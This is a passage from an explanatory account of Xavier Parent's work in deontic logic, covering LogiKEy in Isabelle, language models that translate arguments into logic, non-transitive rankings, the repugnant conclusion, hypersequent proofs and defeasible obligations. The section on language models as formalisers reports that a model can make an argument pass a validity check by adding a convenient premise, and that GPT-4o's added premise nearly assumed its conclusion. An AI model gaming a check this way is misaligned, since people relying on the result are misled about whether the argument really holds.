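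Vague legal language makes it hard to formalise the law. Legislators often leave a term open on purpose so that courts can interpret it in context. Benzmüller and colleagues accept that LogiKEy does not remove this difficulty, and suggest that experts try out precise readings of a term and use the programs to see what each one implies. This seems sensible, but the result then depends on which reading people choose, and they have to defend that choice on other grounds. Lawniczak and Benzmüller found many such terms in the EU's AI Act, which permits police to identify people remotely in real time where this is "strictly necessary" for certain purposes. They suggest using fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth, but have not yet tested it on the Act.

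A more technical worry is that Nitpick searches only finite models. Meder found in a master's thesis that a logic of time and action required infinite ones, so the searches failed. Lawniczak and Benzmüller probably ran into the same problem in 2025 with a related logic. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and Nitpick refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model to show that the axioms were consistent.

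They then tried adding agents to the Carmo and Jones logic. A version with a separate obligation operator for each type of agent could represent violations, but Nitpick found only models with at most two worlds. In a more flexible version, violations were difficult to represent, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world. This is a serious gap for an ethical reasoner, because laws usually impose duties on someone in particular, such as a provider or an importer.

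Benzmüller and colleagues left the use of LogiKEy in real cars, smart homes and robots to future research, and presented the data-protection example as a first step. Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been about encoding laws, teaching, and combining the method with language models.

### Language models as formalisers

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto describe a course at the University of Bamberg in which students of computer science and philosophy test logics in Isabelle. In one exercise, they use Isabelle to find what is wrong with each SDL translation of Chisholm's story. The course now includes a demonstration in which a language model drafts a formalisation, which Sledgehammer and Nitpick then test. These tools can reveal unintended consequences of a draft, but the students still have to judge whether its definitions capture the meaning of the original text.

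Farjami has taken this combination further. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) gave two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, 103 short arguments, 47 of them in the style of bioethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat the patient. Each model translated the arguments into a formal logic, and Isabelle tried to prove their conclusions. If a proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the argument, up to three times.

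They compared first-order logic with three logics embedded through LogiKEy: SDL, system E and the logic of Carmo and Jones. GPT-4o with SDL did best, reaching a valid argument in 78% of cases. First-order logic validated the fewest arguments overall, although it worked best for common-sense reasoning and led to fewer syntax errors. The models made more syntax errors in E and in the Carmo and Jones logic.

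The test covered classical logic, common sense, exceptions, modal reasoning and bioethics, but had no category for violated obligations, the problem for which E was designed. This helps explain why SDL did so well despite its record with Jones and with Peter's data. The success rate also measures whether an argument is valid after revision, and a model can make almost any argument valid by adding a convenient premise. For the feverish patient, the premise GPT-4o generated was that one ought to give the treatment when its benefit is the main consideration and the reason against it no longer counts, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Both models are also old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

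Ciabattoni, Parent's colleague in Vienna, is working on a similar problem outside LogiKEy. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), which Ciabattoni co-wrote, explores whether language models can translate legal provisions into a logic of rules with exceptions.

### What Parent thinks about machine ethics

In the LogiKEy article, Parent, Benzmüller and van der Torre argue that autonomous systems need explicit ethical and legal governance. They argue that when an action is critical, it matters both how the machine arrived at it and whether it passes a separate check against stated norms. They see this check as an extra layer of control over a planner that, ideally, already has sound ethical judgement. They also want the logic to handle violations, because a machine may break its obligations, by accident or deliberately, and will still need to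 reason about what to do next.

Parent published another paper on machine ethics in 2018, with Cramer, Max and Zohreh Baniasadi, a former master's student. *A model for regulating ethical preferences in machine ethics* won a best paper award. It grew out of Baniasadi's thesis, which was about using a logic of action in machine ethics.

Parent's views on AI ethics owe much to a training in philosophy. Parent thinks that computer scientists seldom read philosophy and so miss much of what philosophers have learned. For example, engineers discuss the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five) in connection with AI, but philosophers have been refining answers to it for decades. Parent therefore wants AI ethics to build on this work, and believes that computer science will be more trustworthy the more faithful it is to philosophy. Parent's paper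 on moral particularism is an attempt to do this with logic. Parent also thinks that philosophers pay too little attention to computer science, and that those who want to know whether AI systems really think or reason should look at the latest progress in machine learning and automated reasoning.

These views are about how to design and study machines that follow norms. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre mention artificial general intelligence in passing, when they note that Gewirth's principle had been proposed as a way to limit its impact, but they do not say how great they think the risks from advanced AI are.

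## What has Parent done at TU Wien since 2021?

Parent joined Agata Ciabattoni's group at TU Wien in 2021 as a senior postdoc and has since won two individual research grants. ANCoR ("Axiomatizing Conditional Normative Reasoning") ran from December 2021 to January 2024 with €177,980 from the Austrian Science Fund. LuCi ("Logics for Utilitarian Conditional Oughts") began in December 2025 and runs until November 2028 with €412,740. Parent held a university post in the same group between the two grants. On 12 November 2025 Parent presented a habilitation thesis, *If, Then, Ought. From Logic to Computation*, at the University of Toulouse, with the CNRS researcher Andreas Herzig as mentor.

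### Rankings that are not transitive

ANCoR continued the Luxembourg work of matching axioms with rankings. Its main result is about transitivity. In *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation*, Parent (2024) compared transitivity with weaker conditions from the theory of rational choice. One reason to weaken transitivity is that small differences add up. Suppose you prefer coffee without sugar. You may find no sugar as good as half a spoonful, and half a spoonful as good as a whole one, but still find no sugar better than a whole spoonful. Your ranking is then not transitive, because the ties don't carry over from one pair to the next.

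Quasi-transitivity requires only "better than" to be transitive. If a is better than b and b is better than c, then a must be better than c, but ties need not be transitive. The coffee ranking is quasi-transitive because only one cup is better than another, so there are no three cups where the first is better than the second and the second is better than the third.

Acyclicity is weaker still, and rules out only cycles in which each option is better than the next. Suppose a flat near your office is better than a large flat, the large flat is better than one with a garden, and the garden flat ties with the one near the office. This ranking is acyclic but not quasi-transitive. If the garden flat were better than the one near the office, the ranking would not be acyclic either.

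Being an interval order is a stronger condition than quasi-transitivity. Each world occupies an interval on a scale, and one world is better than another only if its whole interval lies higher. Formally, every world is at least as good as itself, and if a is at least as good as b and c is at least as good as d, then a is at least as good as d or c is at least as good as b. Three overlapping intervals represent the coffee ranking. Now suppose you can holiday in Rome or Oslo, with or without a €100 bonus. The bonus makes the holiday better in each city, but both Rome holidays tie with both Oslo holidays. This ranking is quasi-transitive, but no four intervals can represent it.

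Parent proved that transitivity, quasi-transitivity and acyclicity add no axiom to E or F when "best" means maximal, so that a world is best if no alternative is better. Surprisingly, transitivity alone does not give the extra axiom of G, which also depends on comparability. Suppose you can visit your sister, go to the pub or stay at home and work. Working is better than going to the pub, and visiting your sister is comparable with neither. Visiting her and working are then the best options overall, so you may go out, and in every best world where you go out you visit your sister. G's axiom would imply that, if you go out, you ought to visit her. But neither visiting her nor going to the pub is better than the other, so both are best among the ways of going out, and you have no such obligation.

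Interval orders do add an axiom, known as disjunctive rationality:

**If O(C/A ∨ B), then O(C/A) or O(C/B).**

The holiday example shows how it can fail. The two options with the bonus are the best of the four, so you ought to take the bonus. Now let A be "Rome without the bonus or Oslo with it" and B be "Rome with the bonus or Oslo without it". The two options in A tie, so given A you need not take the bonus, and the same is true of B.

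This cannot happen in an interval order. Suppose C fails in some best A-world u and some best B-world v. If neither u nor v is best among all the worlds where A or B holds, then some B-world x lies wholly above u and some A-world y lies wholly above v. Since y is not better than u, y's interval starts no higher than the top of u's. But x's interval starts above the top of u's, so x starts higher than y. By the same reasoning, y starts higher than x, which is impossible. So u or v is best among all these worlds, and since C fails in both, O(C/A ∨ B) is false.

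Parent also studied a stricter reading of "best", strong maximality, due to the philosopher Richard Bradley. In one example, you can take a holiday in Australia with a $100 bonus, or the same holiday without the bonus but with a visit to the dentist. The second holiday has a series of variants, each slightly more painful than the last, and you cannot feel the difference between neighbours. In the final variant the pain is excruciating, and one might say that this holiday is too different from the one with the bonus to compare. It is then maximal, so it is not true that you ought to take the holiday with the bonus. Strong maximality excludes the painful holiday because a chain of ties connects it to a holiday that is worse than the one with the bonus. On this reading, interval orders in which there is always a best world yield the whole of system G.

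Parent and Benzmüller used Isabelle to check many of the matches between axioms and rankings. The 2023 release solved 82 problems in 1 minute 50 seconds on an Apple M1 computer. Isabelle confirmed that the conditions on the rankings guarantee the axioms, but it did not confirm the converse. The run also did not cover negative results, such as the finding that transitivity alone adds no axiom under maximality. Those results still rest on paper proofs.

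### The repugnant conclusion

Parent and Benzmüller also applied these conditions to a puzzle in population ethics. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described the "repugnant conclusion" that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, implies this conclusion.

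Parent and Benzmüller encoded a smaller version, the mere addition paradox. Everyone in population A has a very good life. Population A+ adds a second group, whose lives are worth living but less good. Population B is as large as A+ and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level slightly above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Three claims about them seem plausible:

| Claim | Reason | Encoding |
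|---|---|---|
| P0: A is better than B | Denying it would lead, by repetition, to the repugnant conclusion | P(A/A ∨ B) and O(¬B/A ∨ B) |
| P1: A+ is at least as good as A | Adding lives worth living does not make a population worse | P(A+/A ∨ A+) |
| P2: B is better than A+ | B has more well-being and more equality | P(B/A+ ∨ B) and O(¬A+/A+ ∨ B) |

The encoding expresses "A+ is at least as good as A" as "A+ is permitted, given A+ or A". To express "A+ is better than A", it adds that A is forbidden.

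If "better" is transitive, the claims conflict, because P1 and P0 make A+ better than B. The philosopher Larry Temkin proposed giving up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller asked whether weakening it would be enough, and tested the claims on three readings of conditional obligation. Besides optimality and maximality, they used a rule of David Lewis's that does not require a best world:

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Optimality | Maximality | Lewis's rule |
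|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Acyclicity | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | consistent | inconsistent in finite models | consistent |
| Interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Transitivity | inconsistent | inconsistent in finite models | inconsistent |
| Transitivity and totality | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

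In their summary, Parent and Benzmüller write that both acyclicity and quasi-transitivity avoid the paradox on every reading. Their own table and proof show that this is too broad. Under maximality, quasi-transitivity avoids it only if there are infinitely many worlds:

1. By P1, some A+-world is best among the worlds where A or A+ holds. Call it w1.
2. By P2, w1 is not best among the worlds where A+ or B holds, so one of these, w2, is better. Since no A-world or A+-world is better than w1, only B holds at w2.
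3. By P0, no B-world is best among the worlds where A or B holds, so one of these, w3, is better than w2.
4. By quasi-transitivity, w3 is also better than w1, so only B holds there too.
5. Step 3 now applies to w3, and so on forever. The chain never returns to an earlier world.

Sledgehammer found the inconsistency only for models with up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. They regard using infinite models as a questionable way to avoid the inconsistency. If worlds can keep getting better without end, there can be no best worlds that meet a given condition, and everything is then obligatory under that condition.

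Under optimality, quasi-transitivity allows finite models, but only if some worlds are not comparable. If all worlds are comparable, optimal and maximal worlds are the same, and the argument above applies again. Quasi-transitivity is therefore little help to someone who thinks any two outcomes are comparable.

The ranking of flats shows that acyclicity works without gaps. The flat near the office stands for A, the large flat for B and the garden flat for A+. A is then better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ ties with A, so all three claims are true on every reading. Nitpick's first model, however, includes a world in which A and A+ both hold, because the encoding doesn't make the populations mutually exclusive.

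A consistent model does not show that the three claims are true. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and John Broome regard the transitivity of "better" as a conceptual truth, so they would presumably reject the ranking of flats. Parent and Benzmüller leave philosophers to decide whether the encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less persuasive.

### Countermodels from failed proofs

With Ciabattoni and the logician Nicola Olivetti, Parent developed a different way to automate system E. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent 2024, first published in 2022) gives E its own proof rules instead of translating it into higher-order logic. The rules work on hypersequents, which are lists of sequents. A sequent states that at least one of certain conclusions follows from certain premises.

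To test a formula, one breaks it into smaller parts using rules, some of which add a new sequent to the list. The rules take "best" to mean maximal. In the version designed for automation, the search always stops. The formula is proved if every branch ends with a list in which some sequent has the same statement as both a premise and a conclusion. Otherwise, one can build a countermodel from a single failed branch, with one world for each sequent.

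Ciabattoni and colleagues illustrate this with the "gentle murder" paradox, which consists of four sentences: you ought not to kill; if you kill, you ought to kill gently; killing gently is killing; and you kill. A search for a contradiction fails and leaves two sequents, which give a model with two worlds, one where you kill gently and a better one where you do not kill. All four sentences are true in the first world, so they are consistent. A second search, for a derivation of an obligation to kill from the last three sentences, also fails. Its countermodel has the same two worlds, but neither is better than the other, so not killing is among the best options.

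The countermodels stay fairly small as formulas grow. This puts validity in E in the complexity class co-NP, where a "no" answer always has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. Validity in classical propositional logic has the same complexity. Parent (2024) concludes in *Report on "Axiomatizing Conditional Normative Reasoning"* that reasoning about conditional norms is no harder than ordinary propositional reasoning. That holds for E, but the known upper bound for F is much higher, and there was no efficient way to extract a countermodel for F.

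For E, the hypersequent method always gives an answer, whereas Sledgehammer and Nitpick can run out of time. It also produces a full derivation, while Parent and Benzmüller found that Sledgehammer listed the facts behind a proof but not the steps. Isabelle is more flexible, because one can add a condition on the ranking or change the meaning of "best" in a few lines, while the hypersequent method needed a new set of rules for F. Parent and Benzmüller could not compare the speed of the two approaches, because nobody had yet built a prover on the hypersequent rules for E.

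### Descriptions, Kelsen and explanations

Dominik Pichler, a doctoral student whom Parent supervises with Ciabattoni, works on obligations that involve individuals. Their paper won the DEON prize in 2023. If you ought to help your neighbour and your neighbour is the mayor, it seems to follow that you ought to help the mayor. Logicians call an operator extensional if it allows such substitutions. Necessity is not extensional, because the mayor is necessarily the mayor but your neighbour is not necessarily the mayor.

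An extensional "ought" threatens to make every truth obligatory. Suppose it is raining. Then "the person who is Anna while it is raining" refers to Anna. In these logics every logical truth is obligatory, so it ought to be that Anna is Anna. If "ought" is extensional, we can replace the second "Anna" with the description, so it ought to be that Anna is the person who is Anna while it is raining. It follows that it ought to be raining.

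Pichler and Parent avoid this in system F by evaluating what is obligatory in one world from the perspective of another. Roughly, a description keeps the reference it has in our world when we consider an ideal world. The long description of Anna therefore still refers to her in an ideal world where the sun is shining, and it does not follow that it ought to rain.

Parent has also written two papers with Ciabattoni and the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that people have a legal duty to do something when the law attaches a sanction to not doing it. *A Kelsenian Deontic Logic* appeared in 2021, and a paper on permission followed in 2023. They wrote both for JURIX, a conference on computing and law.

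Since 2024 Parent and Ciabattoni have supervised Blaž Istenič Urh's doctorate on explaining obligations. The three published *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* at DEON in 2025. The hypersequent paper had already suggested this topic, because a derivation shows which assumptions an obligation depends on and a countermodel shows why a supposed obligation does not follow.

### Obligations with exceptions

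Parent's first DEON paper, in 2000, was about obligations with exceptions. He returned to them in a 2026 paper that responds to an objection by John Horty. Horty's example includes two rules of etiquette, "do not eat with your fingers" and "if you are served asparagus, eat with your fingers". If obligations are defined by ranking worlds from best to worst, these rules imply that you ought not to be served asparagus. No one eats with their fingers in the best worlds. If asparagus were served in one of them, it would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, so people would eat with their fingers there, which contradicts the first rule.

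Horty doubted that a ranking could handle such cases: "I have not seen it done successfully, and I am skeptical." Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, answers with two rankings, one for how good worlds are and one for how normal they are:

1. List the obligations and, separately, statements about what is normal, such as "normally you are not served asparagus".
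2. Let one obligation override another if its condition is more specific, the two requirements conflict, and the general requirement could still be met under the specific condition. This last clause stops "if you kill, kill gently" from overriding "do not kill".
3. Count an obligation as violated in a world if its condition holds there, its requirement fails, and the condition of no overriding obligation holds. One world is at least as good as another if every obligation it violates is also violated in the other.
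4. Rank worlds by how well they fit the statements about what is normal, giving priority to the more specific statements.
5. To evaluate O(B/A), take the most normal worlds where A and B hold and the most normal worlds where A holds without B. The obligation is true if some world in the first group is such that no world in the second is at least as good.

This gives the results Horty wanted. The general rule against eating with your fingers still holds because we judge it in normal worlds, where nobody is serving asparagus. Being served asparagus is not wrong, since eating it with your fingers violates nothing. When there is asparagus, the asparagus rule overrides the rule against using your fingers, but nothing overrides the napkin rule, so it still applies. Without the asparagus rule, the rule against using your fingers would extend to asparagus too. Adding a norm can therefore remove a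 conclusion, as in the non-monotonic logics of Parent's thesis.

The method works only if someone supplies the right statements about what is normal. Without the statement about asparagus, the general rule about fingers no longer holds, because a world where you eat asparagus with your fingers is as good as any other.

The 2026 paper also connects rankings with input/output logic. Each obligation becomes a rule that applies only when no overriding obligation does, so "do not eat with your fingers" becomes "if you are not served asparagus, do not eat with your fingers". If one leaves out normality and evaluates obligations by maximal worlds, the ranking and these rules yield the same obligations. For the truth condition in step 5, Parent proved only that the ranking yields every obligation that the rules do. The result also uses a version of input/output logic that includes the facts in the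 output, which brings back the principle "if a, then a ought to be" that Makinson wanted to avoid.

LuCi, the project that funded this paper, also covers exceptions. Utilitarians say that an action is obligatory if it has the best outcome, but a ranking shows only which outcome is better, not by how much. According to the Austrian Science Fund, LuCi aims to build logics that treat utility as a quantity, whether it is measured by happiness, satisfied preferences or something else. Parent plans to use them to compare forms of utilitarianism, such as those based on single actions and those based on what would happen if everyone followed a rule. The logics should also cover expected utility, adjustments for fairness and differences too small to matter. The project's partners include Ciabattoni, Benzmüller, van der Torre and Parent's doctoral supervisor, Pierre Livet.
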